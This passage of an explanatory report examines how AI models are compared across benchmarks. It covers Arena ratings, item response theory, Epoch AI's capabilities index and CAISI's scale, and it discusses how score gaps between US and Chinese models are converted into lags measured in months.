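| February 2025 | All text requests | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 50.7% | Stanford HAI |
| March 2026 | All text requests | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 55.6% | Stanford HAI |
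| 14 May 2026 | Coding requests | Claude Opus 4.7, 1,563 | GLM-5.1, 1,527 | 36 | 55.2% | Arena |
| 19 June 2026 | Front-end web applications | Claude Fable 5, 1,654 | GLM-5.2, 1,593 | 61 | 58.7% | Arena |
| 22 November 2026 | All text requests | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Between 1,481 and 1,493 | 34 to 46 | 55% to 57% | Arena |
| 22 November 2026 | Software and IT requests | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,549 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 1,529 | 20 | 52.9% | Arena |
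| 4 December 2026 | Web applications in React | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,883 | Qwen4-Max, 1,782 | 101 | 64.1% | Arena |

American models held all of the top fifteen places in the November text ranking, and the fifteenth scored 1,493. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 1,481, so the best Chinese score was between 1,481 and 1,493. The American lead was therefore about the same as in March, although both countries had released several new flagships since then.

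The rows for different kinds of work come from different sets of votes, so the rise from 61 points in June to 101 in December doesn't by itself show that China fell further behind in web development. Narrow categories can also have very few votes. In a French-language ranking from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a Baidu model was first on 21 December with a score of 1,503, but it had only 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points. Its true rank could have been anywhere from first to 38th.

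The React votes, which are far more numerous, also show how much a national gap can depend on one company. Anthropic held the top three places on 4 December. Without its models, the American leader would have been Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 1,794, only 12 points ahead of Qwen4-Max, which was 6 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

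## How are many tests combined into one scale?

Arena's formula for votes also works for test questions, with each question as the model's opponent. The model wins if it answers correctly and loses if it doesn't. Some evaluators use this idea to place models on a single scale of ability. Others take a weighted average of the test scores, as Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index.

### The trouble with averages

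An average is easy to calculate and check, but it can mislead badly if models take different tests. Suppose model A takes only an easy test, model C takes only a hard one, and model B takes both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken | 73% |
| B | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| C | not taken | 50% | 50% |

B did better than A on the easy test, and C did better than B on the hard one, so C is probably the best of the three, but ranking them by average score gives the opposite order.

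*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compared averages with a fitted ability scale, using simulated data on 8 to 12 systems and 4 to 8 test items. When scores were missing and the items differed in difficulty, the fitted scale recovered the true order of the systems but averages did not. However, the simulated data came from the same kind of formula that the fitted scale assumes, so the result is weak evidence about real tests, where that formula may be wrong.

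Averages also treat every percentage point alike, even though a point means more near a test's ceiling than in the middle of the scale.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ (theta) and each question a difficulty δ (delta). The probability *p* that the model answers correctly is

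p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. If the model has a strength of e^θ and the question has a strength of e^δ, the model wins with probability e^θ / (e^θ + e^δ). Dividing the top and bottom by e^θ gives the formula above.

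The odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ try the same question, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the difficulty, δ, cancels out. Using this formula therefore means assuming that the stronger model's odds are the same multiple of the weaker model's on every question, whether the subject is chemistry or hacking.

An evaluator knows only which answers were right, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Models that took several tests link those tests together. In the example above, suppose all the questions within a test are equally hard. B's 82% against A's 73% on the easy test then puts B half a unit above A, and C's 50% against B's 38% on the harder test puts C half a unit above B. C is therefore a full unit above A, and the formula predicts that C would score 88% on the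 easy test, which it never took.

When every model takes every question, this version ranks the models in the same order as an average with the same weights, and only the spacing between them changes. The order is the same because a model's best-fitting ability is the one at which its expected score equals its actual score. Other versions also let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can then get different ability estimates if they miss different questions.

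Saturated tests add little to any of these fits. The information that one answer gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.02 when it is 98%, so about 13 questions at 98% provide as much information as one at 50%. If a model gets everything right, the test sets a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit.

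### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a model's overall score on each benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and two of its researchers co-authored it. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index itself is an independent product and now uses 41 benchmarks.

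The formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why slopes differ: if all of a test's questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to ability near that level and almost blind elsewhere, but if their difficulty varies widely, the test has some sensitivity over a wide range.

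Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points.

Because of these slopes, the same gap in ECI points gives different odds ratios on different tests. In a list of models released up to May 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6. Putting those scores into the formula gives expected results on ARC-AGI of about 94% and 79%, an odds ratio of 4. On WeirdML, the expected results are 74% and 62%, an odds ratio of 1.7.

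The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Arena's ratings, it is therefore meaningless to say that one model's ECI score is some percentage higher than another's.

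Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose scores are mostly very low or very high. It fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and reports a 90% interval around each capability. For each benchmark, the index uses the model's best score across settings such as reasoning effort, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Testing a model under more settings therefore gives it more chances of a lucky high score.

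Scores also shift when Epoch AI refits the scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 9.4 points above DeepSeek V3.2 in Epoch AI's list of models up to December 2025, but the gap was 7.0 points in the later list that includes GPT-5.5. That 2.4-point change is substantial, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about 8 points apart.

### CAISI's scale and the 460-point gap

For its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI used the simplest version, p = σ(θ − δ), and applied it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It chose this version for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain had equal weight, and so did each benchmark within a domain.

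CAISI then converted θ into Elo-style points, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro (3^(460/200)).

| Difficulty of the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it | GPT-5.5 solves it | Difference in points |
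|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard for both | 1% | 11% | 10 |
| Even odds for GPT-5.5 | 7% | 50% | 43 |
| Halfway between the two models | 22% | 78% | 56 |
| Even odds for DeepSeek | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| Fairly easy for both | 80% | 98% | 18 |
| Very easy for both | 95% | 99.6% | 4.6 |

The same gap in ability can therefore look large or almost disappear, depending on how difficult the tasks are. GPT-5.5 would seldom succeed where DeepSeek failed on tasks like those in the last row, but it would do so more than half the time on tasks near the middle of the table.

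The ratio of 12.5 is approximate. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the gap is 460 plus or minus about 40 points, which puts the ratio between 10 and 16. The unit has also changed slightly. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) equated 400 points with a tenfold increase in the odds, which would make the ratio for 460 points about 14.

Odds ratios calculated from CAISI's benchmark scores are much smaller. The largest is about 5, excluding benchmarks where GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. Mixing easy and hard tasks can account for this. Suppose DeepSeek solves a third of a test's tasks 95% of the time, another third 22% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time. If GPT-5.5's odds of success are 12.5 times as high on every task, the overall scores are 39% for DeepSeek and 60% for GPT-5.5, and the odds ratio between those scores is only 2.3. Checking whether mixed difficulty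 explains the whole discrepancy would require the results for individual tasks.

### Whose abilities count?

CAISI's choice of domains has a large effect on the gap. With the five domains weighted equally, the scores in its results table average 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models rank in the same order on the fitted scale, where Opus scored 999. Nearly three-quarters of the 20-point difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek comes from cyber and abstract reasoning. Across the other three domains, the average difference is only 9 points.

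CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't pick the domains to make DeepSeek look bad. But it still had to decide how much weight to give hacking relative to mathematics, and others might reasonably choose differently. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 lists results in four domains and leaves out abstract reasoning, so its overall ratings may not measure quite the same thing as those from May.

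Areas with equal weight can also differ in how much they affect the results. Mathematics has a fifth of the weight on CAISI's scale, but the models in its table all score at least 90% on those tests, so the math scores do little to separate the models.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the ECI to Artificial Analysis' index partly because it relies less on weights chosen by hand. That is true, but the choice of benchmarks still acts as a kind of weighting. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their fit without adding any data. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A field with many published benchmarks can therefore count for more than an equally useful field with only a few.

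A single ability rating can hide differences between kinds of task, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show. Opus 4.6's lead of 199 points implies that it has about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus scored well above DeepSeek, 63% to 46%. But DeepSeek scored slightly higher on all three mathematics tests. Those leads total only about three problems out of 143, so they could be due to chance, but the scale predicts that Opus would lead. A buyer choosing a model for competition mathematics would learn more from the three mathematics scores than from the overall ratings.

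### Filling in the blanks

Fitting a scale when some scores are missing requires assuming that a model would have done about as well on the missing tests as its other results suggest. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's smaller model, has no ARC-AGI-2 score in CAISI's table, so its rating of 749 leaves out a test on which DeepSeek did badly. This makes the comparison with DeepSeek's 800 harder to interpret.

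This assumption is riskier when developers choose which scores to publish, because they have an incentive to leave out the bad ones. Early estimates for Kimi K3 show how much a few extra tests can matter. scaling01 first estimated K3's ECI at 158.3 by converting its Artificial Analysis score. Because that index can't go above 100, the conversion used the inverse of the logistic function to stretch out scores near the top and bottom, which cut the average error by 37% compared with a straight line. After Epoch AI published K3's first results, including a weak one on FrontierMath, a direct calculation gave 155.5.

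*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, uses even sparser data. It places K3 on a scale of overall cyber ability using only ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in one piece of browser software. K3's interval is appropriately wider than those of the other models, but an interval from one benchmark can't show whether K3 is much better or worse at that kind of task than at the rest of cybersecurity.

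Another concern is the small number of models, which was only 35 in CAISI's fit. School exams have many students and relatively few questions, but AI evaluations often have few models and many questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting these scales, using simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread, for example in clusters.

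### How well does one number fit?

Ho and colleagues checked how well each model's single capability number predicted its actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, so the fit accounted for about 71% of the variation. On those with more than 40, it was 0.81. Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

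Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

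The dominant first component has at least two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for comparing countries because, in the second case, a Chinese lab could catch up in coding through targeted work and still be far behind in other subjects.

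Other studies have found different numbers of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and another that found a single factor.

Benchmarks also agree with each other partly because the comparisons include both old and new models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that benchmarks covering a long period will tend to agree more, because models released years apart come out in the same order on almost any test. The latest American and Chinese flagships were released close together, so a single number is likely to work less well for comparing them than these correlations suggest.

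*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to the spacing of the scale. It compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The order of the models may be right, but the distances between them depend on the formula. CAISI's points have a concrete meaning in terms of odds, but only if the odds ratio is about the same across tasks. Converting points into months also depends on the spacing.

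Ho and colleagues accept that capability isn't really one number, but they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative. Their best evidence that it is comes from comparing their capability estimates with "time horizons", which weren't among the benchmarks they combined. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a human would need. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. Both comparisons cover models of very different strength, which makes close agreement easier, but they suggest that the index isn't just a product of Epoch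 AI's choice of tests.

A single scale is especially useful for tracking progress over several years, because few individual tests remain informative for that long. For narrower questions, evaluators can fit a separate scale to each domain. Epoch AI has indices for software engineering and mathematics, and CAISI has one for cyber. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capability, but closer to Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, in cyber capability.

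## How does a score difference become a lag in months?

CAISI's July finding that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 can also be expressed as a lag in months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, so the Chinese model was about six months behind. Months are easier to grasp than points on an ability scale, but there are several ways to convert points to months, and they can give very different lags for the same model.

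### Looking back and looking ahead

scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leading country's models reached the level that the trailing country has now. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the trailing country will need to reach the leader's present level. An evaluator can work out the first from past releases, but the second is a forecast. Most published figures are backward-looking.

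Both are simple to calculate if each country's best score rises along a straight line. Let *G* be today's gap in points, and let *b*_US and *b*_CN be the points each country gains per month. Then

backward-looking lag = *G* / *b*_US

forward-looking lag = *G* / *b*_CN

Suppose the US leads by 6 points and gains 1 point a month, while China gains 0.8. The US was at China's present level 6 months ago, but China needs 7.5 months to reach the present US level. The 6-month figure, the backward-looking lag, grows by 1 − 0.8/1 = 0.2 months every month, or 2.4 months a year. If both countries gain at the same rate, the two lags are equal and stay constant.

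### Filling in the time between releases

Real scores rise in jumps because each developer releases a model only every few weeks or months. Suppose the best US model scored 100 on 1 January, a new one scored 110 on 1 May, and a Chinese model scores 107 on 1 September. No US model scored exactly 107, so the evaluator has to decide when the US passed that level.

Measuring from the nearest US model above, which scored 110, gives a lag of four months. This is the shortest defensible answer, and it is correct if only released models count, since nobody could use a US model that good before May. Measuring from the nearest US model below gives the longest answer, eight months. Interpolating between the two puts the US at 107 in late March, a lag of about 5.2 months. The remaining method is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

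Lags measured by the nearest-above method can change by months overnight. In Epoch AI's list of models up to May 2026, the best Chinese score on 26 January 2026 was DeepSeek V3.2's 146.5. OpenAI's o3 was the first US model to pass that score, on 16 April 2025, so China was 9.4 months behind. The next day, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2. The first US model above that was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag fell to 5.7 months. In April, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out 8.0 months after GPT-5 and just failed to beat it. Kimi K2.6 followed 13 days later with a score 1.7 points higher, which put it 5.0 months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

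thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, describes the same pattern: China looks one day further behind on every day without a release, then seems to catch up when a new model arrives. An average lag therefore depends on whether the evaluator averages over every day or only over release days.

Trend lines smooth out these jumps, but they depend on the shape of the curve and can hide a real change of pace. scaling01 counts one or two such changes in about five years. The first came with reasoning models in the third quarter of 2024, and the second, more debatable, came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when agentic models took off. If a new Chinese model marks the start of faster progress, a line fitted mostly to older models will overstate its lag. The nearest-model methods would reflect the change at once, but also any fluke score.

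CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in two ways and got about the same result. The lines it fitted for the two countries were roughly eight months apart, and V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

### The published estimates

DeepSeek V4 has at least three published lags. DeepSeek says in its paper that V4 trails the leading models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article. It compares V4's reasoning and agentic abilities with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were between 4.4 and 5.2 months old at the time. But CAISI read DeepSeek's published benchmark results as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's own tests gave a lag of eight months. All three lags are for the same model, so the differences come from the choice of tests and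 how people interpreted the results.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its later estimate is that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The best Chinese models on Epoch AI's list in that period were open-weight, so the later figure is probably close to the national lag. Still, the four-month average covers only a few releases over a few months, while the seven-month average covers three years.

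Other estimates are judgments that draw on several kinds of evidence. In July 2026, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. thezvi put it at no less than four months, with a median guess of six. The think tank CNAS gave a range of three to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the report. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at roughly two or three months, down from 12–14. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months.

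The table also includes the estimates for Kimi K3. One is by Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, whose report *China has caught up in frontier AI* is quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

| Date | Lag | What it compares | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Best Chinese and US models | ECI | Epoch AI |
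| January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Best open-weight and closed models | ECI | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | Developer's own judgment | DeepSeek, in Council on Foreign Relations |
| May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 16 benchmarks, trend lines | CAISI |
| July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months; trend 2.9 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | Artificial Analysis' index | scaling01 |
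| July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months; trend 6.1 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | Estimated ECI | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | 8.6 months, forward-looking | Moonshot and Claude Mythos Preview | Estimated ECI, Moonshot's trend | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | "A matter of weeks" | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | Judgment | Fedasiuk, in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce |
| July 2026 | 3 to 5 months | Chinese and US models, or open and closed | Judgment | Interconnects |
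| July 2026 | At least 4 months, median guess 6 | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | Judgment | thezvi |
| September 2026 | 3 to 12 months | Chinese and US models | Think-tank report | CNAS, in Huxiu |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Chinese models and their competitors | News analysis | Ahmed |

The joint assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI is newer than CAISI's eight-month figure, but it covers only cyber ability.

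### Kimi K3's three lags

Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8 and below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index. When K3 came out on 16 July, Opus 4.8 was 49 days old and Fable 5 was 37 days old, which gives scaling01's lags of 1.6 and 1.2 months. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before K3, doesn't affect the calculation because Fable 5 had already passed K3's level.

On the ECI, scaling01 estimated K3's score at 155.5, just above GPT-5.3 Codex (released on 5 February) and below GPT-5.4 Pro (released on 5 March). That estimate implies a lag of 5.3 months counting from the GPT-5.3 Codex release, or 4.4 months counting from the GPT-5.4 Pro release.

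The two indices disagree because K3 is much better at some things than others. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in Artificial Analysis' index, according to scaling01, and these are among K3's strengths. It came first in Arena's front-end votes, so it had no lag in that area. But The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models score close to 90%. scaling01 notes that K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, so its lag in difficult mathematics is more than seven months.

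The ECI figure is also less precise than it looks. In Epoch AI's May list, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 155.9, slightly above K3's 155.5 instead of slightly below it. K3's neighbors then become GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag becomes 5.3 to 7.1 months. A difference of less than half a point is enough to cause this change, and the 90% interval on K3's score is much wider, from 153.9 to 158.2. If we apply the nearest-above method to the two ends of that interval, the lag could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months, even before allowing for errors in the US scores.

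The forward-looking figure of 8.6 months is instead Moonshot's projected lag behind Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model with restricted access. scaling01 puts that model at about 161 on the ECI. Moonshot's trend line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The 90% interval for the lag is 7.1 to 10.6 months. The trend line for the best Chinese models as a group reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, for a lag of 11 months.

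These counts start in April, more than three months before K3 came out. Measured from K3's launch, Moonshot's expected wait was only about 5.3 months.

Earlier catch-up times make a forecast of eight or nine months look reasonable. On Epoch AI's list, it took 9.4 months for a Chinese model to beat o3 and 8.4 months for one to beat GPT-5. Yet K2.6, the model that beat GPT-5 by more than a point, came out only 5.0 months after the first US model that scored higher than it. So when releases are far apart, the time to catch a particular model can be much longer than the backward-looking lag on the day it is caught.

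### Had China caught up?

Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) similarly said that K3 had caught up to models that defined the US frontier only weeks earlier.

By one measure, Artificial Analysis' index, K3 was five to seven weeks behind, and scaling01 accepts that this index matches users' experience well and focuses on economically useful tasks. For a company that mostly wants a coding agent, the index may be more relevant than a general scale that includes research mathematics.

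K3 is much weaker evidence that China had caught up in general. Even on the index that favors it, the national trend lines were almost three months apart. thezvi points out that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the model was about as good as expected from past progress. Moonshot itself said K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

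Supporters of the parity view also point to where K3's abilities came from. US companies often attribute Chinese progress to *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says K3 shows that Chinese capabilities are real and not just distilled. According to Interconnects, distillation contributed relatively little, while thezvi thinks it clearly contributed but accounts for nowhere near all of K3's abilities. If Chan is right, China has a better chance of keeping the lag short, but this doesn't change how long the lag was in July.

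### What release dates hide

A release date is when customers could first use a model, which may be long after the developer finished it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described.

The correction is easy to write down. If US developers wait *d*_US between finishing a model and releasing it, and Chinese developers wait *d*_CN, then

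lag between finished models = lag between releases + *d*_US − *d*_CN

If US labs release a model six weeks after finishing it and Chinese labs take two weeks, the real lag is four weeks longer than the release dates suggest. Developers seldom disclose these delays. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by US labs could add about a month. According to thezvi, Moonshot didn't submit K3 for a voluntary 30-day White House review. Chinese labs may also hold finished models before release, which would partly offset the US delays.

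Changes in these delays can look like changes in the lag. If US companies started testing their models for a month longer before release, the lag between releases would shrink by a month without any Chinese progress. scaling01 suspects that K3 appeared to catch up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic held back stronger models over legal uncertainty about releasing them. This is plausible, but it rests on a guess about which models the companies had finished.

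Anyone measuring the lag also has to decide whether to count restricted models, which only some users can access. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program that Fortune (2026) describes as helping makers of critical infrastructure find and patch software flaws. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models. For K3, the choice doesn't change the nearest-model lag, because other US models had passed K3's level before Mythos Preview was announced. It matters more for the size of the American lead and for the forward-looking lag.

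It will also matter for the backward-looking lag once a Chinese model gets close to Mythos Preview's level. Claude Fable 5, which was open to ordinary customers, scored about 160 on the ECI, nearly the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, so two evaluators who agree on the scores could still disagree by that much about the lag.

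### Is the gap widening?

Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%. Percentages like these don't translate directly into months, and benchmark saturation alone can shrink them.

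McGuire suspects the opposite, because US companies are using AI to speed up the development of their next models. According to Interconnects, catching up with a known approach takes fewer resources than inventing the next one, so Chinese labs might still keep pace.

scaling01's trend lines give contradictory forecasts. On Artificial Analysis' index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, they never do. The slopes for individual developers show how much depends on one company and even one model. Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's slope falls to 18.1. Nobody had measured Mythos Preview on the ECI directly, so its score of 161 comes from converting Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166.

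A rough calculation from the best scores shows how uncertain the national slopes are. The best Chinese score rose from 145.8, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, to K3's 155.5 a year later, or about 10 points a year. The best US score rose at about 12 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026. If these rates continued, the backward-looking lag would grow by about two months a year. But if K3's true score is at the top of its 90% interval, China gained almost 13 points a year and the lag was slowly shrinking. If it is at the bottom, China gained about 8 points a year and the lag was growing by more than three months a year.

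The lags on release day also show no clear trend. By the nearest-above method, Qwen3 was 3.3 months behind in July 2025, K2.5 was 5.7 months behind in January 2026, K2.6 was 5.0 in April, and K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 in July. The ECI data are consistent with a roughly constant lag during the first half of 2026, but are too noisy to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

Extending the two lines separately also assumes that neither country's progress depends on the other's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, consider what would happen to the gap if US companies deliberately slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the US, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. If the US-derived part is large, Chinese progress would slow too, and today's lag would be a poor guide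 to how quickly China could catch up.

### A month is not a fixed amount of progress

thezvi accepts that the lag in months has fallen but adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one. As an example, The Decoder reports a British government estimate that the lag of open models in cyber ability fell from six to ten months at the start of 2025 to four to seven. thezvi thinks the shorter lag represents roughly the same amount of progress.

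scaling01 estimates that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time were eight months, it could handle tasks only 1.7 times as long.

The ECI doesn't show a steady acceleration, however. The best US score rose by about 1.75 points a month between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o3 in April 2025, a period that includes the arrival of reasoning models. It rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. A six-month lag therefore corresponded to about 10 points in the earlier period and 7 in the later one. Task length and the ECI scale progress differently, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

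Epoch AI puts the gap for open-weight models in 2026 at four months, or 8 points. At a steady pace, the frontier would be rising by 24 points a year. But OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Readers told that the gap is "four months" might therefore imagine a much smaller difference than if they were told it is "the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5".

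## Do Chinese models score lower on tests they could not have seen?

DeepSeek wrote that V4 was three to six months behind the best American models, but CAISI estimated about eight months. The estimates differ partly because DeepSeek relied mostly on published tests, while CAISI included two that DeepSeek could not study in advance. Evaluators call a test *private*, or held-out, if they withhold its questions or answers from developers. V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5 on both private tests.

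### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, seven of them public. One of the private ones, PortBench, is CAISI's own. In this test, the model gets a working command-line tool (a program operated by typing commands) and has to rewrite it in another programming language. Its score is the percentage of hidden checks that the new version passes.

The other is the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model must work out the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without any training. The set is called semi-private because a limited number of outside parties may have seen it.

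| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
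| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% | 33 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
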